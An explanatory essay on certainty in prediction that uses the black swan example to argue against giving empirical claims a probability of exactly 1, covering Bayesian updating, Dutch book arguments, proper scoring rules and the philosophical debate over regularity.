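# Certainty in prediction: black swans and the case against giving empirical claims a probability of exactly 1

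## What a probability of 1 claims, and what a black swan is

Until the end of the 17th century, every swan Europeans had recorded was white. In the 2nd century, the Roman poet Juvenal wrote of a bird as rare on earth as a black swan, and Londoners of the 16th century used "black swan" for anything impossible. In 1697, a Dutch expedition under Willem de Vlamingh saw black swans in Western Australia.

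The bird has since become the standard example in a debate about certainty. Many statisticians and philosophers hold that nobody should give a claim about the world a probability of exactly 1, however much evidence supports it, because evidence could then never correct the claim and the reasoning behind it may be faulty. Others find that rule too strict. The phrase "black swan" also has a newer meaning, which overlaps with the old one less than the shared name suggests. In *Prologue to The Black Swan*, the writer and former options trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2007) used it for an unforeseen event with very large effects, and most people who use the phrase today mean something like that.

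### Credence, odds and calibration

Philosophers call a degree of belief in a claim a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a ship will dock tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 that it will. Credences must also be consistent with one another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the usual rules. If exactly one of a list of possibilities must be true, no possibility has a negative credence, their credences add up to 1, and the credence in any claim is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

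Under these rules, every truth of logic must have a credence of 1. "Either this swan is white or it is not" is true in every possibility on the list, so its probability is the sum of all their probabilities, which is 1. The rules describe an ideal reasoner, since no human being can give a credence of 1 to every logical truth, including those nobody has noticed yet. "All swans are white" is an *empirical claim*, which means its truth depends on how the world is, and the rules alone do not determine what credence to give it.

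The philosopher David Hume drew much the same line in 1748. Thought alone can establish that three times five is half of thirty, but "the contrary of every matter of fact is still possible", even for the sun's rising tomorrow. His problem of induction goes further. Any step from the swans people have seen to those they have not assumes that nature is uniform. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the problem as a dilemma. Pure reasoning cannot prove that nature is uniform, since a change in nature involves no contradiction, and an appeal to experience takes the uniformity for granted. Philosophers still dispute whether some argument could show that the next swan is *probably* white, but if Hume is right, no argument can show that it must be white.

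Even if every empirical claim could be false, it takes a further principle to conclude that every empirical claim needs a credence below 1, because possibility concerns what could be so and a credence measures how confident someone is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the questions that divide Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who treat learning as the revision of credences in the light of evidence.

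*Odds* express a credence as the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 0.8 gives 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Differences between credences near 100% are easier to see in odds than in percentages. Going from 90% to 91% moves the odds from 9 to about 10, while going from 99% to 99.9%, a smaller step in percentage points, moves them from 99 to 999. At exactly 100%, the formula divides by zero, so there are no finite odds.

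*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster gives to claims and how often those claims turn out true. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims to which she gives a probability of 90% turn out true.

| Stated probability | Odds | False claims to expect in 10,000, if the forecaster is calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 10 |
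| 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 1 |
| exactly 100% | no finite odds | 0 |

Calibration is a property of a batch of claims, so one dry day does not show that a 90% forecast of rain was bad. The 100% forecasts in the bottom row are different, because a single false claim shows that the stated probability was wrong. However, a flawless run of 1,000 claims is poor evidence that a forecaster deserved to say 100% and not 99.9%. If the claims are independent and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, she still has a 37% chance of making no errors (0.999 to the power of 1,000).

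### What people mean by "100%"

A speaker who gives a probability of 100% has often rounded a slightly lower figure. A display that rounds to whole percentages shows "100%" for anything from 99.5% upward, or odds of at least 199 to 1. A person who says 100% because 99.9% sounds fussy still allows a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. This rounding is harmless in conversation but less so when somebody else has to act on the figure, since 99.5% and 99.99% can both appear as "100%" and the first allows fifty times as many errors.

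At other times "100%" expresses a decision to stop doubting. A surveyor may accept that her measuring tape is accurate and get on with the job, even though she knows that tapes stretch. For a garden wall, checking the tape isn't worth the effort, but she would check it for a railway tunnel, where a mistake would be more serious. Her credence that the tape is accurate is the same in both cases, which is a fairly good sign that her acceptance is not itself a probability. Philosophers have long studied belief in this all-or-nothing sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many Bayesians regard it as secondary to credence, and Richard Jeffrey argued in 1970 for doing without it.

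A probability of exactly 1 is much stronger. The numbers on the list must add up to 1, so if one claim gets all of it, every possibility incompatible with that claim gets 0. Suppose a naturalist in 1690 had a credence of exactly 1 that all swans are white. He then gave 0 to black swans in Australia, a continent Europeans had mostly not seen, to grey swans in Siberia, and to odd-coloured swans on any lake that nobody had visited. A colleague with a credence of 0.999 had 0.001 to spread over all these possibilities. De Vlamingh's report could then raise the colleague's small credence in black swans, but it could not raise the naturalist's credence of 0, at least if he followed the standard rule for learning from evidence.

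The British statistician Dennis Lindley advised people to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths, and called this Cromwell's rule. The rule applies only to probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so people can still round a probability that is very close to 1, or act on a claim that is nearly certain.

### Taleb's definition, and who is surprised

A Black Swan, which Taleb capitalizes, has three attributes. It is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Once it has happened, people make up explanations that make it look predictable. His examples include the outbreak of war in 1914, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the market crash of 1987. The spread of the Internet is another, so a Black Swan need not be a disaster. *On the Plumage of Birds*, a note in the second edition's prologue, adds that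 it also counts when something highly expected fails to happen. So when someone gives a claim a probability of nearly 1 and it turns out false, the failure may be a Black Swan if it matters enough.

The discovery of actual black swans was not a Black Swan in Taleb's sense, because it had no extreme impact; he remarks that the sighting might have interested a few ornithologists. In a further note to *On the Plumage of Birds*, he says that his problem differs from that of the philosophers. They ask whether an exception is possible, while he asks how exceptional events affect predictability and how people can survive the bad ones and profit from the good ones. I take this to mean that his Black Swans add rather little to the *logical* case against probability 1, since one harmless bird is enough to refute "all swans are white". They do add a reason to care about the last fraction of a percent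 below certainty. *Fat tails*, found in distributions where extreme values are common enough to dominate totals, strengthen that reason, although Taleb (2020) insists in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that they only make Black Swans worse and do not define them.

Whether an event is a Black Swan depends on the observer. A turkey that a farmer feeds every day grows more confident of the next meal each time, and is most confident on the evening before its slaughter. Bertrand Russell told the same story about a chicken in 1912. The slaughter is a Black Swan for the turkey but, in Taleb's phrase, a White Swan for the butcher. Taleb says the same of the attacks of September 11, 2001, which surprised the victims but not the people who planned them. The discovery of black swans in Australia is another example, since the people who already lived there had never supposed that all swans were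 white.

In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper, the economists Barth and Schreft (2025) instead want a definition that does not depend on the observer. They define a black swan as an event with large effects that lay outside human experience, so that its occurrence shows the prevailing understanding of the world to have been wrong. Their examples include the atomic bomb of 1945 and the COVID-19 pandemic. This definition probably still depends on an observer. It seems to replace the individual observer with the common wisdom of the day, and the bomb did not surprise the physicists who had built it. Taleb, by contrast, called the pandemic a *white* swan because he thought it certain that a global pandemic would come at some time. Both descriptions can be right, because "there will be another pandemic" and "most of the world's schools will close in the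 spring of 2020" are different claims. A person could have been nearly sure of the first without ever having considered the second.

### Rare, underrated and missing events

Barth and Schreft's second complaint, which holds up better, is that definitions of black swans tend to conflate "rare" with "unpredictable." A person can call an event rare only if they have already thought of it and have a roughly correct idea of how often it happens. Someone who has never thought of the event has no opinion about its frequency. The complaint matters for certainty because a surprise can reveal different things about the model that failed to predict it, and sometimes it reveals no fault in the model.

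Take a river model that puts the chance of a flood over the town wall at 1% a year, and suppose that this figure is correct. One spring the flood comes. The townspeople may be astonished, but nobody has to repair the model: a 1% chance every year adds up to a 26% chance over thirty years. Taleb's name for a rare and consequential event that stays consistent with the statistics is a *grey swan*. (Barth and Schreft use the same term for events that people know to be possible but whose probabilities they do not know, so the colours do not carry over from one author to another.)

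Now suppose the engineer had assumed the wrong distribution, so the model gave the same flood a probability of one in a million. The flood would still be on the list of outcomes, but its probability would be far too low. In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, Terje Aven (2015) counts such events as one type of black swan, which people do not believe will occur because they judge the probability negligible.

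It can be hard to tell from a single flood whether the town was unlucky or the model was wrong. Taleb offers a test he calls Wittgenstein's ruler, after the question of whether one is using the ruler to measure the table or the table to measure the ruler. Suppose there are only two candidate distributions, the bell curve and one in which extremes are far more common, and an observation falls six standard deviations above the average. Under the bell curve this has a probability of about one in a billion, so it is better to conclude that the bell curve was wrong than that something so improbable has just happened. The test needs a rival distribution for comparison, and it can be applied only after the extreme observation, which is too late to warn the town about the flood.

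The black swans of 1697 are the same kind of case as the flood whose probability was underrated. Europeans could already imagine a black swan, as Juvenal had, but they gave almost no credence to the existence of one.

A model can leave an event out entirely instead of giving it too low a probability. A model of daily share prices, for example, may allow for a fall as steep as that of October 1987 but not for a day when the market does not open. The New York Stock Exchange stayed closed after the September 11 attacks until September 17. Such omitted events are usually called *unknowns*, and *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction* says that people cannot judge the probability of possibilities they have never imagined. Aven separates these "unknown unknowns" from "unknown knowns", which the analyst does not know about but somebody else does. The turkey's slaughter was an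 unknown known, because the butcher knew it was coming.

A forecaster can also assign a probability of exactly 1 without noticing, by leaving out a possible outcome. Suppose an election forecaster gives one candidate a 55% chance of winning and another 45%. These add up to 100%, so she has given a probability of exactly 1 to the claim that one of these two people will win, though she may never have considered how sure she was of it. That claim is empirical and could be false, because a candidate could die or withdraw, a third candidate could win, or a court could annul the vote.

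## What goes wrong with a probability of exactly 1 in updating, betting and scoring

The naturalist of 1690 who was certain that all swans are white could not learn from de Vlamingh's report if he followed the standard rule for revising credences. A few lines of algebra show why, and they apply to any claim with a probability of 1. People also argue against certainty by pointing to the bets it permits and the scores it receives, but those arguments are weaker than the algebraic one.

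### Updating

Philosophers call the standard rule *conditionalization*. When someone learns a piece of evidence E and nothing more, her new credence in a claim H should equal her old credence in H given E. The usual definition of that quantity is a ratio:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

In words, she takes all the possibilities in which E is true and works out what share of their credence belongs to those in which H is true too. Bayes' theorem is the same ratio with both parts written out:

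P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0 and the second term in the brackets disappears. This leaves P(E | H) divided by P(E | H), which is 1. The probability of H therefore stays at 1 whether the evidence is a rumour or live black swans. By the same algebra, a probability of 0 stays at 0.

The cancellation fails only if E had a probability of 0, because the ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined. The naturalist gives "a black swan exists" a probability of 0, so if he learned exactly that, the rule would leave his new credence undefined.

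He will rarely be in that position, because in Europe he hears of black swans only through letters and sailors' stories, and he always gave some probability to such reports being false. The formula therefore has a value, but his credence in white swans stays at 1, so a report can change only his other beliefs. Suppose he was 99% confident that a captain was reliable, and certain that a reliable captain would never report a black swan unless there was one. When the captain reports one, his credence that the captain is reliable falls to 0. If the captain then sends home a specimen, the naturalist has to conclude that somebody dyed it. His certainty about swans has now given him false beliefs about the captain and the specimen as well.

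Lindley named Cromwell's rule after a letter of 3 August 1650 in which Oliver Cromwell begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was to leave "a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He wrote that one in a million was enough, but that if you gave it no probability at all, an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would leave you unmoved.

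Good evidence quickly raises even a probability of one in a million. This is easier to see in odds, because Bayes' theorem then gives the new odds as the old odds times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. Someone rolls a six-sided die out of sight. A bell has a 20% chance of ringing if the die shows a 1, and a 10% chance if it shows any other face. The bell rings. The odds of a 1 were 1 to 5 and the likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds are now 2 to 5, a probability of 2/7, or about 29%.

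Suppose a colleague of the naturalist starts with odds of 1,000,000 to 1 that all swans are white. Three reports of black swans then arrive from ships that had no contact with one another. Each report is 1,000 times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true, so each divides her odds by 1,000.

| Reports so far | Colleague's odds that all swans are white | Colleague's probability | Naturalist's probability |
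| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

Before the first ship came in, the two people's probabilities differed by one part in a million, too little to notice in ordinary conversation. After the third ship, they disagree almost completely, although they have heard the same reports and agree on how strong each one is.

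Richard Jeffrey's rule for updating on uncertain evidence does not help the naturalist. Suppose the naturalist glimpses a dark bird at dusk. The glimpse might raise the credence that the bird was black to 0.7 and lower the credence that it was merely in shadow to 0.3. Under Jeffrey's rule, the new credence in a claim is the average of the old credences in that claim given each possibility, weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. But a claim that started at 1 has a credence of 1 given every possibility whose initial probability was above 0, so the average is also 1.

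Other philosophers have changed the definition of conditional probability. Tang notes in *Regularity Reformulated* that conditionalizing can lower a credence of 1 if conditional probabilities are basic, as Alan Hájek has proposed, and not ratios of other probabilities. Michael Rescorla (2019) has worked out a form of conditionalization for evidence that had a probability of 0. With such a theory, the naturalist could have decided beforehand what to believe if he learned the thing he had ruled out. That solves the 0/0 case, but it doesn't change how he updates on the sailor's letter, because the letter had a probability above 0 and the ordinary ratio still applies to such evidence.

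### Log odds and infinite evidence

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the multiplication in each update into addition. Yudkowsky follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in measuring log odds in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds. Odds of 10 to 1 are 10 decibels, 100 to 1 are 20, and even odds are 0. A claim with a probability of 0.0001 starts at about −40 decibels. Evidence that is 100 times likelier if the claim is true adds 20, which brings the claim to about −20 decibels, or a probability of about 0.01. In the swan example, the colleague starts at 60 decibels and each report subtracts 30.

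On this scale, the distance between two credences is the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about 0.02 decibels, which almost any piece of evidence supplies. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels, even though the change in probability is about eleven times smaller. A probability of 1 has no position on the scale because its odds are not finite, and the decibels grow without limit as the probability approaches 1.

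Yudkowsky concludes from this that reaching certainty would take infinitely strong evidence. A piece of evidence has a finite strength in decibels as long as it had some chance of turning up even if the claim was false. Any finite number of such pieces has a finite total strength, so a person who starts below 1 and learns only from evidence of this kind will never reach 1.

This argument rests on the premise that evidence always has some chance of misleading. The change of scale is not enough by itself, because probabilities and log odds convert into each other without loss, and someone could reply that 1 only looks far away in decibels. If a piece of evidence could not occur unless the claim were true, its likelihood ratio would be infinite and one update would be enough to reach 1. A black swan has the same force against "all swans are white", since it could not exist if the claim were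 true. But an observer only has the appearance of a black swan, which a swan covered in soot would also give him. The premise therefore seems right to me for claims about the outside world in all ordinary cases, though a reader who thinks that some experiences cannot mislead will want exceptions.

Yudkowsky goes further and proposes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not an integer. He acknowledges that this creates a problem, because many theorems assume that the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. He replies that even a die has outcomes nobody lists, such as landing on its edge or being hit by a meteor. Lindley's weaker rule, which leaves logical truths at 1, is enough for the argument about evidence.

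### Bets

A person's credences also commit her to prices for bets. Arguments of this kind start from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's idea that someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim may buy or sell, for 60p, a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The price scales in proportion to the stake.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. She may pay 60p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and 60p for one that pays £1 if it does not. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she spends £1.20 to get £1. A Dutch book argument also needs a principle connecting this loss with irrationality. *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism* (2018) calls it the Domination Thesis: credences are irrational if they require choices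 that are guaranteed to leave a person worse off than refusing the bets would.

The naturalist's certainty alone does not expose him to a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports a theorem that Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny proved independently in 1955. Roughly, if a person's credences obey the probability rules, no finite set of bets at prices matching those credences guarantees a loss. A credence of 1 that all swans are white, with 0 that some are not, obeys the rules.

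The naturalist is vulnerable to something milder, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls an almost-Dutch book in *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*. Pettigrew starts with a person who has a credence of 0 in a claim that could be true. She is permitted to give away a ticket that obliges her to pay £1 if the claim is true. The equivalent for a credence of 1 is to pay £1 for a ticket that returns £1 if the claim is true. If the naturalist buys such a ticket on the claim that all swans are white, he gets his pound back if they are and loses it if they aren't.

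| Credences and bets | Result if the claim is true | Result if the claim is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 in the claim and 0.6 in its opposite, both £1 tickets bought | lose 20p | lose 20p |
| 1 in the claim, £1 ticket bought for £1 | nothing | lose £1 |
| 0.999 in the claim, £1 ticket bought for 99.9p | gain 0.1p | lose 99.9p |

In decision theory, refusing the £1 ticket *weakly dominates* buying it, because refusing is never worse and is sometimes better. The colleague with a credence of 0.999 risks almost as much, but she could also gain. Abner Shimony used this kind of bet in 1955 to argue against certainty. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes his definition, under which a bettor is at fault if he "can at best lose nothing" and loses in at least one possible case.

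This complaint is weaker than a Dutch book, partly because the loss may never come and partly because the bettor's own credences don't expose it. The woman with the two rain tickets can calculate that she will lose 20p, and nothing in her credences lets her dismiss that loss. The naturalist gives a credence of 0 to the only situation in which his ticket loses money. By his own lights the bet is exactly fair, so he has no reason to take it or avoid it. To show him that he is mistaken, a critic has to persuade him that the losing case deserves a credence above 0, which is the point in dispute. Tang adds that some claims cannot produce the loss at all, since nobody can bet on her own existence and lose. Ordinary claims about the world, such as that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, can produce it.

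The naturalist can also decline a fair bet. But suppose somebody offers him a penny to stake his house, worth £300,000, on all swans being white. If he cares only about the average result in pounds, he should accept, because his credence of 1 gives the bet an expected gain of a penny. His colleague, whose credence is 0.999, would want at least £300. This is no longer an almost-Dutch book, because the naturalist gains a penny if he is right, but it is probably a better test of what people mean by "100%", since few who say it would accept the bet.

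Pettigrew also shows that moderate credences can imply a certainty the forecaster hasn't stated, and that this exposes her to bets she can lose but never win. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that tomorrow will be rainy, and also 0.5 that it will be both rainy and hot. Together these imply a probability of 0 that it will be rainy but not hot. Her credences permit her to sell for £5 a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, and to buy for £5 a ticket that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. The two bets cancel if the day is dry or if it is both rainy and hot, but she loses £10 if it is rainy and not hot. Pettigrew sketches a proof that such bets exist whenever someone's credences imply a probability of 0 for some possibility, even if none of the credences is extreme.

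There is one way in which a certain person can run into a guaranteed loss, and it catches people who try to be open-minded. Suppose the naturalist has a credence of 1 in white swans, thinks there is a 10% chance that a ship will bring a report of a black one, and plans to drop to 0.5 if it does. His plan departs from conditionalization, which would keep him at 1. David Lewis devised a set of bets against such plans. At the naturalist's own prices, a bookmaker sells him three tickets:

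- £1 if a report comes and all swans are white, for 10p
- £1 if no report comes, for 90p
- 50p if a report comes, for 5p

He has paid £1.05. If no report comes, he collects £1. If one comes, he collects 50p, and because his credence is now 0.5, he sells the ticket on white swans back for another 50p. Either way he loses 5p.

The bookmaker has to know the plan beforehand. The encyclopedia's entry points out that nobody can guarantee a profit from the naturalist if he changes his mind when the ship arrives without having planned to. Still, the example is awkward for anyone who says "I'm 100% sure, but I would reconsider if I saw good evidence." If the speaker means the 100% literally and the plan is firm, the plan conflicts with the 100%. More often, I suspect, the speaker has rounded up from somewhere above 99%, and then planning to reconsider is what conditionalization requires.

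### Scores

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known, and a poorly chosen one can reward false certainty. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a page of teaching notes, includes among its examples the absolute loss, which is the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). If a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 0.7, but only 0.3 for reporting 1. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not minimizes their expected penalty by reporting a probability of 1.

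A rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster expects her lowest penalty when she reports her actual credence and a higher one from every other report. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play, in 1950. His *Brier score* squares the distance:

Brier loss = (forecast − outcome)²

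If her credence is q and she reports p, she expects a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first part, which is smallest when p equals q. (Some authors add up the squares for both outcomes, "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

The *logarithmic score* is strictly proper too. It looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −log(probability given to the actual outcome)

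Under the logarithmic score, using natural logarithms, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.995 receives a penalty of 0.005 if it happens and 5.3 if it does not. If she gives it 1 and it does not happen, the penalty is infinite, because she gave the actual outcome a probability of 0. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) allows for this in its general theory of yes/no and multiple-choice forecasts, where a score may be infinitely bad only if the forecaster gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.

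Suppose 1,000 events come up and 995 of them happen. Several forecasters each gave the same probability to every event.

| Probability given to every event | Total log loss | Total Brier loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 33.0 | 5.000 |
| 0.995 | 31.5 | 4.975 |
| 0.9999 | 46.2 | 4.999 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.000 |

In both columns, the lowest total is at 0.995, which was the actual frequency, and 0.9999 scores better than 1. The columns differ in where 0.99 ranks. Under the log rule, the forecaster who said 0.9999 has a much worse total than the one who said 0.99, and almost all of it comes from the five failures, which add 9.2 each. Under the Brier rule, she does slightly better than the one who said 0.99. The forecaster who said 1 all 1,000 times ties with the one who said 0.99, because 1 and 0.99 are equally far from 0.995.

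Such reversals are a general feature of scoring. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. So whether a false certainty ruins a forecaster's score or damages it only slightly depends on the rule, and the choice of rule has to be justified separately.

The best argument for the log rule is its connection with updating. A forecaster's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the whole record, if she treated the events as independent. The totals of 46.2 and 31.5 differ by 14.7, which means that the forecaster at 0.995 gave this record a probability about 2.4 million times as high as the forecaster at 0.9999 did. Someone using Bayes' theorem to decide which of the two to believe would multiply the odds in favor of the forecaster at 0.995 by this number, which is a likelihood ratio.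 The forecaster at 1 gave the record a probability of 0, so Bayes' theorem rules her out. Statisticians use the same quantity when they fit models by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the model that gives the data the highest probability and so has the lowest log loss. *Scoring Rules* notes that "log loss" is the name used in machine learning.

One argument for the Brier score is that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a failed forecast of 100%, which can hide large differences between forecasters. If one forecaster says 100% a million times and is wrong once, and another says it a million times and is wrong on half of them, both have an infinite log loss, though anybody would rather have the first one's advice. Rounding can also lead to an infinite penalty. A careful forecaster who believes 99.7% might enter 100% because the form accepts only whole percentages. If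 the event then doesn't happen, no later success can make her total finite again. Under the Brier rule, the penalty for a single forecast is at most 1.

Leonard Savage also published a mathematical argument for the Brier score in 1971. If a forecaster reports 1 when the right probability is 0.995, the expected extra penalty per event is 0.000025 under the Brier rule and infinite under the log rule. If the forecaster reports 0.995 when the right probability is 1, the extra penalty is again 0.000025 under the Brier rule, but 0.005 under the log rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, for events with two outcomes, this extra penalty can be the same in both directions only if it grows with the square of the distance between the two probabilities, as Brier's does. Anyone who thinks an error of a given size should carry the same penalty in either direction therefore has a reason to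 choose the Brier score.

Whether a scoring rule should penalize overstating and understating a probability equally depends on what people do with the forecast. If an engineer stops inspecting a dam because somebody told him its failure was impossible, overstating the safety by half a percentage point is far worse than understating it by as much. For a choice between two picnic dates, the difference hardly matters. Waghmare and Ziegel report that the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. A site that uses the log score can avoid the infinite penalty by capping the forecasts it accepts.

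Neither the log rule nor Brier's gives a forecaster a reason to abandon a certainty she really has. If her credence is exactly 1, she expects a penalty of 0 from reporting 1 and a positive penalty from reporting anything else. The log rule's infinite penalty applies only in a case to which she gives no weight. The almost-Dutch book left the naturalist unmoved for the same reason. But a forecaster with a credence of 0.995 has an overwhelming reason under the log rule not to round up to 1, because her expected penalty would be infinite.

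### Just below 1

Cromwell's rule forbids only probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. The naturalist could obey it by moving from 1 to 1 − 10⁻³⁰, and the formal objections would no longer apply. Bayes' theorem could now move his credence, his log loss would always be finite, and his £1 ticket would cost a tiny fraction less than £1. In practice he would behave much as before. His odds are about 10³⁰ to 1, or 300 decibels. The three reports that took his colleague from near-certainty to disbelief would leave him at 10²¹ to 1, and he would need ten such reports to reach even odds. He would still stake his house to win a penny. If he gave this probability to all 1,000 events in the table, the five failures would bring his log loss to about 345, eleven times that of the forecaster at 0.995. Many computer programs would still treat his probability as 1, because the usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers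 stores 1 − 10⁻³⁰ as exactly 1.

Hardly anyone could justify such a high credence. A calibrated forecaster who had made one claim with that credence every second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10¹⁷ by now. She would expect to wait more than two trillion times as long again for her first error.

The ten reports would have to be independent, and reports about the same thing rarely are. Sailors talk to each other, copy each other's charts and sell stories to the same printers. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that, even if all swans are white, a single hoax or shared mistake would produce every report that ever comes in. Then the reports together, however many there are, can be at most a million times likelier if the claim is false than if it is true. That is 60 decibels, enough to bring the colleague down from a million to one to about even odds, but it would still leave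 the naturalist at 10²⁴ to 1.

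## The philosophical dispute over whether probability 1 is ever rational

Cromwell's rule has a counterpart in philosophy called *regularity*, the principle that a rational person gives every possible claim a credence above 0. Someone who follows it gives a credence of 1 only to claims that could not be false. Philosophers disagree about what "possible" means and about whether anyone can follow the principle when there are infinitely many possibilities.

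### Four meanings of "possible"

Abner Shimony and John Kemeny, both writing in 1955, and later Rudolf Carnap had *logical* possibility in mind. Tang states Shimony's requirement as a rule for conditional credences, under which a person may have a credence of 1 in p given q only if q logically implies p. If q is a truth of logic, she may therefore be certain of p only if p is one too. The main argument for this version is that a person who breaks the rule will accept bets that she can lose but never win.

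Kemeny also worked out how to satisfy the requirement in a language with finitely many sentences, as Easwaran (2014) explains in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*. Each complete description of the world that the language can express gets a number above 0, and the numbers add up to 1. Three unrelated yes-or-no claims, for example, produce eight descriptions. The credence in a claim is the sum of the numbers for the descriptions in which the claim is true, so the credence is 0 only if the claim is true in none of them.

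David Lewis (1980) used *metaphysical* possibility instead, so that a claim may have a credence of 0 only if it is true in no possible world. Anyone who starts with a credence of 0 in a claim that is true in some world, he argued, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Lewis applied the principle only to a person's initial credences, before she has any information about the world.

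Robert Stalnaker preferred *epistemic* possibility, which is compatibility with what a person knows. The fourth reading is *doxastic* possibility. On one definition, a claim is doxastically possible for someone if she is not certain that it is false. In his talk *Staying Regular?*, Hájek calls this the most plausible version of regularity, then argues that it also fails.

| Version | A credence of 1 is allowed only if the claim is true in | Awkward consequence |
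| --- | --- | --- |
| Logical | every case that the laws of logic permit | "Clinton is the number 17" needs a credence above 0 |
| Metaphysical | every possible world | "Water is H2O" may have a credence of 1, though chemists had to discover it |
| Epistemic | every case compatible with what the person knows | "No asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE" may have a credence of 1 once somebody knows it |
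| Doxastic | every case the person takes seriously | the same, once somebody firmly believes it |

The Clinton example is Hájek's and the others are Tang's. Tang objects that the epistemic and doxastic versions are too permissive, because our evidence about asteroids in 400 BCE is good but open to challenge. The doxastic version even allows the naturalist of 1690 to give black swans a probability of 0, because he is certain that there are none, so they are not a doxastic possibility for him.

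The logical and metaphysical versions, however, prohibit some certainties that look reasonable. The world might have contained no thinking beings, so both versions require a person to give that possibility a little credence, even though she could not consider the question if it were true. Tang adds that someone having an experience of blackness can arguably be certain that she is having it. These are empirical claims, and a credence of exactly 1 may be right for them, but they are very different from claims about swans, floods or elections.

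### The dart

Hájek's main example is a dart with an infinitely fine tip, thrown at random at a line from 0 to 1. The probability that it lands in a given stretch of the line equals the length of that stretch. The dart could land on any point, including the exact midpoint.

The dart has a probability of 1/10 of landing in a stretch of length 1/10 around the midpoint, and a probability of 1/1,000 of landing in a stretch of length 1/1,000. The midpoint lies inside every such stretch, however short, so the probability of hitting it is less than 1/n for every positive whole number n. The only real-valued probability that meets this condition is 0. "The dart will miss the midpoint" is therefore an empirical claim with a probability of exactly 1, even though the dart could land there and make it false.

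Some points on a line must have a probability of 0, even if the probability is spread unevenly. At most ten points can have a probability of 1/10 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. In the same way, at most n points can have a probability of 1/n or more, for any positive whole number n. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so if every point had a positive probability, someone could list all the points by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on and adding the finitely many new points at each stage. But Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that the points of a line are *uncountable*, meaning that no list, even an infinite one, contains them all.

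This argument works only if there are uncountably many outcomes. Someone who tosses a coin until it lands heads may need one toss, two, three or any other number. These outcomes can have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1.

Hájek then shows what the zeros do to the rest of standard probability theory:

- If the dart lands on the midpoint, a person who learns this should have a credence of 1 that it landed there. The ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.
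- Two events are independent, by the usual definition, if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities. Since 0 = 0 × 0, landing on the midpoint counts as independent of itself.
- A free ticket that pays a million dollars if the dart hits the midpoint has an expected value of 0, the same as having no ticket. But the ticket cannot do any harm and might make its owner rich.

Hájek would take the ticket, and he regards the case as a counterexample to expected utility theory as usually interpreted. Obeying regularity can also cause trouble for that theory if rewards can be infinite. Someone who gives a one-in-a-trillion probability to an infinite reward for whistling has to value whistling infinitely, along with every other act that might conceivably bring such a reward.

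A second way to violate regularity is to have no credence at all, not even zero, in something possible. Some sets of points on the line cannot consistently be assigned a length, so the dart's landing in one of them has no probability. Several philosophers also hold that a person cannot assign probabilities to her own options while she is choosing among them. Hájek admits that this is controversial, but it is enough for his argument if such gaps are sometimes permissible.

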